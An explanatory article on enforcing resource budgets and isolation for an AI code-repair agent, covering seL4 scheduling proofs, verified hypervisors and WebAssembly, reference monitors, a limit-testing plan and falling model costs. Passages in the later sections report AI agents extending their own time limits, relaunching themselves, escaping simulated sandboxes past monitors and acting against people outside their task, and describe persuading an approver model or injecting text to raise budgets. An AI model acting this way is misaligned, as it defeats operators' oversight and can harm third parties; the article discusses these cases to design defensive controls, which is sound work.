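The third property, availability, means that one program cannot deny another program the resources allocated to that other program. Of the three properties, this is the closest to a resource budget. After start-up, seL4 hands all free memory to a first program, which divides it among the others. The kernel never takes more memory for itself. To create another thread, a job has to give up some of its own memory for the kernel's record of that thread. A job that starts with 4 GiB therefore cannot use up another job's memory by making the kernel store data. Linux, by contrast, has to track such data and count it against the right group.

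Few operators could move the repair service to seL4 directly, because the kernel provides no file system or network software. The usual solution is to run Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4, so that a fault in Linux stays inside the virtual machine. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the company Neutrality is building a cloud hosting platform this way, with a proof of isolation between customers.

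### Processor-time budgets in seL4

The standard version of seL4 does not budget processor time. It gives each thread a priority, and a busy high-priority thread can keep lower-priority threads from running at all. That is a problem in a drone, where the network driver has to respond quickly but must not delay the flight controls. In *Scheduling-Context Capabilities*, Lyons, McLeod and colleagues (2018) designed a version of seL4, known as MCS, for mixed-criticality systems like this.

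In MCS, a thread can run only if it has a scheduling context, a kernel object that grants a budget C of processor time in each period T on one particular core. A thread with C = 20 ms and T = 100 ms can use at most 20% of that core.

The kernel returns each piece of used budget one full period after the thread began to use it. In this example, the thread runs for 5 ms, waits for a file, and then has a long calculation to do:

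| Time | What happens | Budget left | Budget due back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | the thread starts | 20 ms | none |
| 5 ms | it waits for a file | 15 ms | 5 ms at 100 |
| 60 ms | it starts calculating | 15 ms | 5 ms at 100 |
| 75 ms | the kernel stops it | 0 | 5 ms at 100, 15 ms at 160 |
| 100 ms | it runs again | 5 ms | 15 ms at 160 |
| 105 ms | the kernel stops it | 0 | 15 ms at 160, 5 ms at 200 |

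The thread never uses more than 20 ms in *any* 100 ms window. The Linux quota resets at fixed times, so with the same figures a thread could run continuously for 40 ms across a reset. Over a long job, the two limits allow about the same total CPU time.

The kernel can record only a limited number of budget returns for each context. According to seL4's *MCS Extensions*, the default is two, and a thread that stops and starts more often than that loses the rest of its budget until the next period. The thread may therefore get less time than its budget allows, but never more. An operator can allow more records for a thread that is interrupted often.

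A program cannot raise its own budget. Any program with spare memory can create a scheduling context, but the context starts with a budget of zero. Setting the budget requires a separate right, and there is one such right for each core. The operator's supervising program should hold these rights and not pass them to the jobs.

MCS can also charge a service's work to the program that requested it, which control groups cannot do. The program lends its scheduling context to the service until the reply arrives, so the work uses up the caller's budget. If the budget runs out before the service replies, the kernel can notify a handler, which might grant a little extra time, cancel the request or stop the caller. Services can also have their own contexts, and work done on those doesn't count against the caller's budget, so an operator who wants callers charged has to set up the lending arrangement.

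seL4 (2026) announced on July 22 that MCS has a functional correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V, an open processor design, as of release 16.0.0. The proof for 64-bit Arm processors is under way. This came sooner than expected, since Heiser had written in March that the verification would finish in 2027.

The proof shows that the code follows the specified budget rules, but it does not by itself show that those rules let every important thread finish on time. In the May talk *MCS Safety*, Heiser (2026) describes the formal treatment of scheduling as unfinished and gives September 2027 as the target for a general method of proving that threads meet their deadlines.

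### Correct behaviour can still be late

*Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof shows a kernel behaves as specified, "not necessarily that it does so in time". An operation that returns the right answer could meet the specification whether it took a microsecond or an hour.

seL4 rarely lets anything interrupt an operation inside the kernel, so a thread whose budget expires during an operation keeps the processor until the kernel reaches a point where it can switch. Lyons and colleagues put the precision of budget enforcement at twice the kernel's worst-case execution time (WCET), the longest that any kernel operation can take.

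Researchers calculate that maximum from the compiled kernel, because measurements of a running kernel may miss the slowest case. An analysis tool maps every path through the code, takes a limit on how often each loop can repeat, and uses a model of the processor to estimate the time for each block of instructions. A solver then finds the slowest path.

seL4 had such an analysis in 2011, the first for a kernel of its kind. By about 2017 it was unusable. The tool behind it, Chronos, had no maintainer, and Arm had stopped publishing the instruction timings that the calculation needs. The kernel had also changed. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* notes that the old analysis covered 32-bit processors and a much simpler kernel without MCS.

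Sillitoe and colleagues rebuilt the analysis for MCS on 64-bit RISC-V with a newer tool, Heptane. The kernel has 154 functions and 50 loops, but a block of code can take a different time depending on which function called it. Counting each case separately turned 3,200 blocks into 1.5 million. At first, the tool recalculated blocks whenever an earlier result changed, and it never finished. After the blocks were processed in a better order, the cache analysis for the whole kernel finished in about an hour.

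The first complete run gave a worst case of about 21 million cycles. That is 21 ms on a 1 GHz processor, so budget enforcement would be precise only to about 42 ms. This is more than the example thread's entire budget of 20 ms, and far too coarse to enforce the limit in Heiser's example of a network driver allowed 2 microseconds in every 10.

The figure of 21 million cycles is not a safe upper limit, because the calculation used placeholder instruction times, applied the same limit to every loop, and covers only a single core that executes instructions in order. Trustworthy Systems describes the timing results as "not yet meaningful". Proved loop limits would probably lower the figure, while real instruction times could raise or lower it. Sillitoe and colleagues plan to take instruction times from the published design of an open RISC-V processor and loop limits from proofs about the C code.

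For the repair service, it hardly matters if the kernel stops a 30-minute job 42 ms late, but the same delay could be dangerous in a car. A car's designer can reduce the worst-case delay by withholding slow operations from programs that do not need them. Trustworthy Systems gives the example of deleting kernel objects, which tends to be the slowest operation.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the processor behaves as its published description specifies, and they model caches and the memory management unit (which controls each program's access to memory) in simplified form. An attack called Rowhammer can change stored data by repeatedly reading nearby memory, even if the kernel's code has been proven correct. The confidentiality proof also does not cover information that programs may leak through differences in timing.

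The code that starts the kernel is unverified too. If it gave two jobs the same piece of memory, they would interfere with each other even if every later operation were correct.

The assumption most likely to affect an AI service is that the kernel runs on one core. The repair service allows each job 2 CPUs, so it would need a multi-core configuration, which the finished proofs do not cover. It could stay within the proofs by running everything on one core, but it would be much slower. Verification of a design with a separate kernel on each core is in progress.

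These assumptions have failed in practice. Release 16.0.0 fixed a fault that could crash the whole system on some 32-bit Arm processors, including in verified configurations. The fault involved cache maintenance, which the proof assumes works correctly. Triggering it required a program with fairly broad rights over memory, so common ways of building systems on seL4 did not expose it. The same release fixed a flaw that could let a virtual machine and its manager take over the kernel in an unverified configuration for Intel-compatible processors. An operator should therefore check which processor and settings a proof covers before relying on seL4.

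After that release, developers audited the code that the proofs leave out, and Anthropic reported some of the problems they fixed in release 17.0.0. The seL4 Foundation also reports a completed confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. That proof must cover the version without MCS, because the functional correctness proof for MCS on 64-bit Arm was still unfinished when release 16.0.0 came out. A buyer who combines the two announcements could easily think that a single version has the guarantees of both.

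### AWS's verified isolation engine

Most operators are more likely to encounter formal verification through a cloud provider. AWS now runs a verified component called the Nitro Isolation Engine on all its rented machines with Graviton5 processors. It sits beneath the hypervisor, the software that runs many customers' virtual machines on one computer. The hypervisor can reach a customer's memory, processor state or devices only through the engine.

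*AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) lists the proved properties as confidentiality and integrity, functional correctness, memory safety, and the absence of runtime errors. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) adds that each verified operation terminates. Guaranteed termination is weaker than a time limit, because the operation may still take any finite amount of time.

The proved properties do not cover resource use. The ordinary hypervisor still handles scheduling and resource allocation, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*. If it gave a customer's virtual machine half the processor time the customer had paid for, it would not violate any proved property. Isolation does help indirectly with memory, since a virtual machine cannot expand into memory that privately belongs to another.

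AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that AWS assigns hardware so that customers' machines never share a core's closest caches, which also removes one way for a busy neighbour to slow them down. The proofs do not cover this assignment.

The verification covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and AWS plans to extend it. It assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler used to build the engine are correct. seL4's tools check the compiled code, so using seL4 requires less trust in the compiler.

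Graviton5 machines would better protect the repair service from other AWS customers. They would not separate two repair jobs inside the same rented machine, so the service would still need Firecracker, gVisor or a separate rented machine for each job.

### Verified WebAssembly

Researchers have also proved parts of WebAssembly sandboxes. VeriWasm, published by Evan Johnson and colleagues in 2021, checks compiled programs and accepts only those whose machine code stays within its own memory and follows permitted paths. If a compiler mistake broke the sandbox, VeriWasm would reject the program before it could escape. vWasm, published by Jay Bosamiya and colleagues in 2022, is a compiler with a proof that every program it produces stays inside the sandbox.

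Both leave out the host functions, through which a program reaches files and the network. WaVe, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2023, is a verified set of such functions. Its proof shows that the functions preserve memory safety and give a program access only to the files and network connections it is allowed to use.

None of the three proofs limits processor time, so a program that loops forever inside its own memory satisfies all of them. Wasmtime's fuel counter stops such a program, but the counter's code has been tested, not proved correct. The proofs do more for memory, because a program confined to a 64 MB region cannot use more than 64 MB there, but they do not limit how much memory the host allocates on the program's behalf.

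| System | What its proofs cover | Limit on processor time | Limit on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 without MCS | code meets specification; integrity, confidentiality and availability on some processors | no | programs use only memory they have received |
| seL4 with MCS, 64-bit RISC-V | code meets specification | budget rules, without a proved bound on delay | same rules for handing out memory |
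| Nitro Isolation Engine | code meets specification; integrity and confidentiality | no | virtual machines cannot enter each other's private memory |
| VeriWasm, vWasm and WaVe | programs stay within their memory and permitted access | no | size of the program's own region |

### The falling cost of proofs

Few systems have proofs like these because they take so much work to write. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the original seL4 effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Each line of code therefore took 23 lines of proof and about half a working day. Heiser gives a lower figure of 11 person-years, which excludes the time spent developing reusable proof tools.

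Heiser also says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size. By that rule, a specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the work, or about 1,100 person-years. Splitting a system into modules reduces the work, but the rule helps explain why researchers started with a microkernel rather than Linux.

AI has made proofs cheaper to write. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). That averages almost 1.5 million lines per library, seven times the length of the original seL4 proof. People could not have written that much by hand at a reasonable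 cost.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the new proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. They show that, for any input under 64 MB, each program exits without a crash, memory error or failed internal check in a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. An image-decoding library could still produce the wrong picture. The seL4 proof, by contrast, covers the kernel's full behaviour, so dividing its 20 person-years by the effort for one library would not fairly measure the saving.

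Long machine-written proofs can be as reliable as short human ones. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that a small, trusted program checks every step and rejects an invalid proof, so the AI can try again. The check does not show whether the specification is the one the operator needed. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

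This makes some parts of a budget system better candidates for verification than others. "The sandbox is safe" is hard to state precisely because it depends on the processor, the kernel and every device the sandbox can reach. The requirement for the gateway's token ledger is much simpler: settled use plus reservations must never exceed the job's cap, however many calls arrive at once. The ledger is also small enough to keep separate from the rest of the gateway. An operator with a limited verification budget should probably start by verifying that requirement, and also that a crash and restart cannot restore tokens already used. Even a verified ledger would depend on the provider's usage reports and on every model call going through the gateway.

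## Testing the limits and judging how far to rely on them

The need to send every model call through the gateway is an example of an old rule in computer security. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the rule for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may use. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every attempt must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

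Anderson showed how an existing system failed all three. The hardware of a Honeywell computer kept each user's program within its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with this check turned off, even when working on a user's behalf. Counting the operating system as part of the mechanism did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

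If an operator exempts a program from the check, that program becomes part of the mechanism and has to meet the other two conditions itself. Suppose the repair service has a small program that summarizes test logs by calling the model with its own access key. The operator then has to examine that program as carefully as the gateway, and taking away the key is usually simpler.

### What a budget needs as well

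A reference monitor can give the same answer every time a program tries to read a file. A budget also needs a reliable count, because whether a job may make another model call depends on everything it has used so far. The need for this count adds the last four conditions in this table.

| Condition | What can happen to the repair service without it |
|---|---|
| jobs cannot tamper with the mechanism | a job raises its own limit |
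| all use goes through it | a script with its own key uses tokens that nobody counts |
| it is small enough to check completely | a bug that nobody has found lets a job past the limit |
| it measures correctly | a gateway that counts only 80% of tokens turns a limit of 1,000,000 into 1,250,000 |
| its counts survive restarts | each restart gives the job another 1,000,000 tokens |
| simultaneous requests cannot spend the same balance | ten calls each spend the last 92,000 tokens |
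| it refuses work when it cannot count | the job has no token limit while the ledger's database is down |

The service's limits meet these conditions to different degrees. Linux, which enforces the processor, memory and process limits, is far too large to check completely, while the token ledger is small enough. A customer cannot inspect a provider's spending cap, so they can only test it and read the documentation.

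Under the last condition, the service refuses every call while the database is down, which turns an accounting fault into an outage for all customers. Operators may want to drop the condition for that reason. The rate limits from the section on spending caps hold spending to $1.50 a minute, so two hours of uncounted calls would cost at most $180, which some operators could accept. But a single looping job could use that whole allowance of 66 million tokens, 66 times its budget.

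The service can survive short faults and still enforce the limit if the ledger deducts a block of, say, 100,000 tokens from the job's balance in advance and assigns it to one copy of the gateway. If the database fails, that copy keeps serving the job from the block and refuses calls when the block runs out. The total stays within the budget because the ledger has already deducted the block. However, the job cannot use any unspent part of the block elsewhere until the gateway returns it.

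### Keeping limits where the service cannot write

A repair agent edits files until a test passes, and it can also edit any limit stored in those files. It may raise a limit even if it has no goal of getting more resources, because when a slow test fails after 60 seconds, changing 60 to 600 is the shortest fix, and sometimes the right one. According to *The AI Scientist* (2024), an automated research system sometimes tried to extend its own time limit when its experiments ran over.

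The agent should therefore be free to change the project's own settings, but the service should keep its limits outside the sandbox, in a place where the job has no permission to write. The job must also be unable to reset its recorded use to zero, replace the counting program or open a new account for itself, since any of these would let it get around its limit without raising it.

An agent can also have indirect write access to its limits. If another model approves requests for a larger budget, the agent can raise its own limit by writing a persuasive request, and an attacker can do the same through text the agent reads. It is safer for a person or a fixed rule to decide, such as a rule that allows one increase of 200,000 tokens per job.

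Some flexibility in time limits is harmless. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes AI agents that carry out research with human participants. The coding agent sets the timeout for its own programs, but the time allowed is the smaller of that timeout and a fixed ceiling. The agent can therefore stop a stuck program early but cannot give it more time than the operator intended.

Limits enforced outside the sandbox still depend on the model being unable to escape it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models told to escape weak simulated sandboxes got past a monitor more often than earlier models did. An operator should therefore reassess the sandbox whenever the service switches to a stronger model, even if nothing else has changed.

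### A test plan for the repair service

The tests below should run on a separate machine and a separate provider account with a low spending cap, so that a failed limit does little damage. A small program that returns prepared answers can stand in for the model, so the tests are nearly free and the operator does not have to wait for a real model to misbehave.

The limits come from earlier sections. The permitted overshoot is a choice, and the operator should write it down before running the test.

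| Test | Expected result | Permitted overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory hog:** a command fills memory 100 MB at a time | the kernel kills the command at 3.5 GiB, and the harness and other jobs keep running | 16 MiB, briefly |
| **Runaway processes:** a command tries to start 300 idle processes | the kernel refuses new processes at the limit, and the harness can still save the patch | none |
| **Endless loop:** a command runs eight busy threads and ignores requests to stop | the supervisor kills it after five minutes and a ten-second grace period | 11 seconds |
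| **Process left behind:** a command starts a web server in the background, then times out | the command's control group is empty and the server no longer answers | 1 second after the kill |
| **Oversized result:** a command prints 1 GB of text | the model receives at most 20,000 bytes, including the location of the full log | none |
| **Simultaneous calls:** ten calls that could each use 92,000 tokens arrive with 100,000 left | one call runs and the gateway refuses the others | none |
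| **Restart in mid-job:** the gateway crashes when the job has used 900,000 tokens and reserved 48,000 | the job has 52,000 tokens available and keeps its original deadline | none |
| **Meter down:** the gateway loses its connection to the ledger | the gateway refuses new calls, and running calls finish within their reservations | none beyond tokens already deducted |

A test can pass even though the test program never reached the limit. Linux assigns physical memory only when a program first writes to it, so a program that requests 5 GiB and never uses it will stay under the memory limit. The operator should first run each test program with a higher limit to confirm that it exceeds the normal one. The operator should also get the result from outside the component being tested. For the memory test, that means reading the kernel's `memory.peak` file from outside the sandbox instead of relying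 on the harness's report.

The process test may expose a design flaw in the service. The 256-process limit covers the whole job, including the harness, so a command that uses up the limit may leave the harness unable to start the program that saves the patch. Limiting the tools group to 240 processes reserves 16 for the harness, just as the lower memory limit reserves memory for it.

Accidents like these have happened in runs of *The AI Scientist*. In one, the system wrote code that kept relaunching itself until a person stepped in. In another, its code saved a checkpoint at every update and used nearly a terabyte of storage. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), a later paper on the same system, repeats both cases and attributes them to minimal sandboxing. The repair service should therefore add a ninth test, in which a command writes files until the storage quota stops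 it.

The endless loop can test the processor limit at the same time. Over 310 seconds, a job limited to 2 CPUs can use about 620 CPU-seconds. If the kernel's `cpu.stat` file shows an increase of nearly 2,480 CPU-seconds on a machine with eight free cores, the limit is not in force. A second version should make the harness itself hang, to check that the supervisor still ends the job within 30 minutes.

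The oversized result needs to be as large as 1 GB because some harnesses read a command's whole output into memory before shortening it. Such a harness would exceed the 512 MiB set aside for it and crash, even though the model is meant to receive only 20,000 bytes. To avoid this, the harness has to write the output to a file as it arrives.

The test of simultaneous calls needs many repetitions, because a faulty gateway may exceed the budget only when two calls arrive at almost the same instant. If it exceeds the budget in 1% of attempts, the chance of missing the fault is 37% with 100 attempts and 5% with 300. The calls should also go through different copies of the gateway.

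For the restart test, the operator should crash the harness and the supervisor as well as the gateway. If a restarted supervisor measures the 30 minutes from its own start, the job could run for almost an hour. The meter test needs two versions, one with the ledger's database switched off and one with it responding very slowly, because a gateway may correctly refuse calls when it cannot connect but let them through when its request times out.

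### What passing the tests shows

If the service passes, its limits stopped the tested overruns on the versions and settings used. This is useful evidence because many budget failures have simple causes, such as a limit that is off by default. The result can become outdated even if the operator changes nothing, as it would have when OpenAI's project limits stopped blocking requests. Operators should rerun the tests after every change to the kernel, sandbox, gateway or model, and at regular intervals for limits that another company enforces.

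However, the tests cannot guarantee that a job has no other way to use resources, because each one covers only a route that somebody thought of. Anderson made this objection to "tiger teams", groups that test a system by trying to break into it. Their results depend on their skill, and fixing the flaws they find does not show that they found them all. If a team fails to get in, which had not happened to any known team by 1972, the most anyone can say is that the system's security is "unknown".

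This is slightly overstated, since a month of failed attempts by skilled attackers is some evidence that a system is hard to break. But 300 successful repetitions of the simultaneous-call test are a different kind of evidence. They all sample the same event, so the operator can use them to estimate how often a fault would have appeared. The failed attacks don't allow a similar estimate, because they can't sample routes that nobody has thought of, and an attacker or a persistent model needs only one such route.

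An operator can instead reduce the number of possible routes. If the sandbox's network blocks every destination except the gateway, the operator has to check only the network filter and whatever the gateway can reach, rather than find each outside service that might run a model. This is a much smaller task, though it still assumes that code can't escape the sandbox.

Comparing the provider's bill with the gateway's ledger can reveal routes that the tests missed, because it does not depend on guessing the routes in advance. If the provider bills 41.3 million tokens for a day and the ledger shows 40 million, the other 1.3 million either bypassed the gateway or went through it uncounted. The comparison comes too late to prevent that use. It works best if the service has its own provider account, so that other programs do not add to the bill.

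### Limiting use does not limit harm

A job can pass all of these tests and still do serious damage, such as deleting a database. One model call is enough to request the command, and the repair job's first call costs only 1.5 cents. Any token limit low enough to prevent that call would also prevent the first useful one.

Budgets limit harm that requires a lot of resources, such as a huge bill or a machine too busy to serve other customers. They can also limit harm that grows with the number of actions, if they cap the actions themselves. For example, a limit of five emails per job, enforced by the mail server, would stop a short script from sending 10,000 emails, but a token budget would not.

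The patch itself may also be harmful. A patch that removes a password check might be only two lines long, and the service would produce it within its compute, memory and time budgets. A person or a separate test has to examine the patch before it reaches users.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes changes made after AI agents with internet access acted against real people outside their task in a small number of runs of a hacking test. AISI paused its riskiest tests of this type, then tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and reconsidered how it designs the tests. AISI calls the agents' actions sustained, so a smaller budget might have shortened them, but it would also have limited the authorized work. Restricting where the agents could connect addressed the problem more directly.

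Comparable restrictions on the repair service would let the agent work on a copy of the repository and submit its patch to a separate branch, with no credentials for the live system. The agent could download packages only from an approved collection. Some legitimate jobs would fail because they need packages outside that collection, and somebody would have to review those requests.

### What the same budget buys later

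Budgets also become looser over time, even if nobody changes them. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Over two years, that is

13 × 13 = 169.

At that rate, the forty-call repair job that costs $2.16 today would cost about 1.3 cents in two years. A budget left at $2.16 would then buy model work that costs about $365 today, so each job could do far more without the operator spending more.

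When the same money buys more work, a service may be able to do things it couldn't before. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and the budget covers one attempt. If the same budget later covers 169 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁹, or about 82%. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the budget would no longer reliably keep the agent from solving the problem.

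The 169-fold figure is uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn that their numbers "should not be read as exact", and their estimates range from 7-fold a year for some games to 19-fold a year for mathematics, or 49-fold to 361-fold over two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, or 25-fold to 100-fold over two years.

The age of the ability also matters. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily in between, the total fall over those two years is about 350-fold. Over the following two years, the cost would fall at most about 22-fold, even if the rate stopped slowing. A budget should therefore become less restrictive much more slowly for routine repairs than for work that the best models have only just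 learned to do.

These estimates also cover only the model. Li and colleagues calculated that sandbox processors and memory made up 16% of an agent's cost with GPT-6 Sol. If that cost stayed the same while the model's cost fell 169-fold, the whole job would become only about six times cheaper. The amount of work allowed by a dollar budget covering both would therefore grow much less than under a budget covering model calls alone.

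A job limited to 1,000,000 tokens can't use more when tokens get cheaper, but a better model may achieve more with each one. A token limit should therefore loosen more slowly than a dollar limit, though the difference can't be worked out from a price list.

Operators can review their budgets as prices fall. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, put the average price fall at about 47% a quarter, so a fixed sum buys roughly 1.9 times as much after three months. Over a year, the increase would be 13-fold, so quarterly reviews would leave much less change to correct than annual ones. At each review, the operator can rerun a sample of ordinary jobs on the current model and lower the budget to fit. It makes sense to repeat this whenever the service changes models, since a single switch can account for most of a year's change.

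This works well as long as customers want the same jobs done more cheaply. If they want larger jobs for the same price, the operator has a good commercial reason to leave the budget alone. Restrictions on actions are more useful in that case because falling prices do not weaken them. For example, a service without credentials for the live database cannot get them by buying more tokens.

Those restrictions also need reviewing, since a more capable model may be able to do more with the same permissions. An agent that can only submit patches for approval could still cause harm by writing a flaw too subtle for the reviewer to notice. When the operator reruns the sample jobs to adjust the budget, the reviewers should also examine some patches with planted flaws to find out how many they miss.
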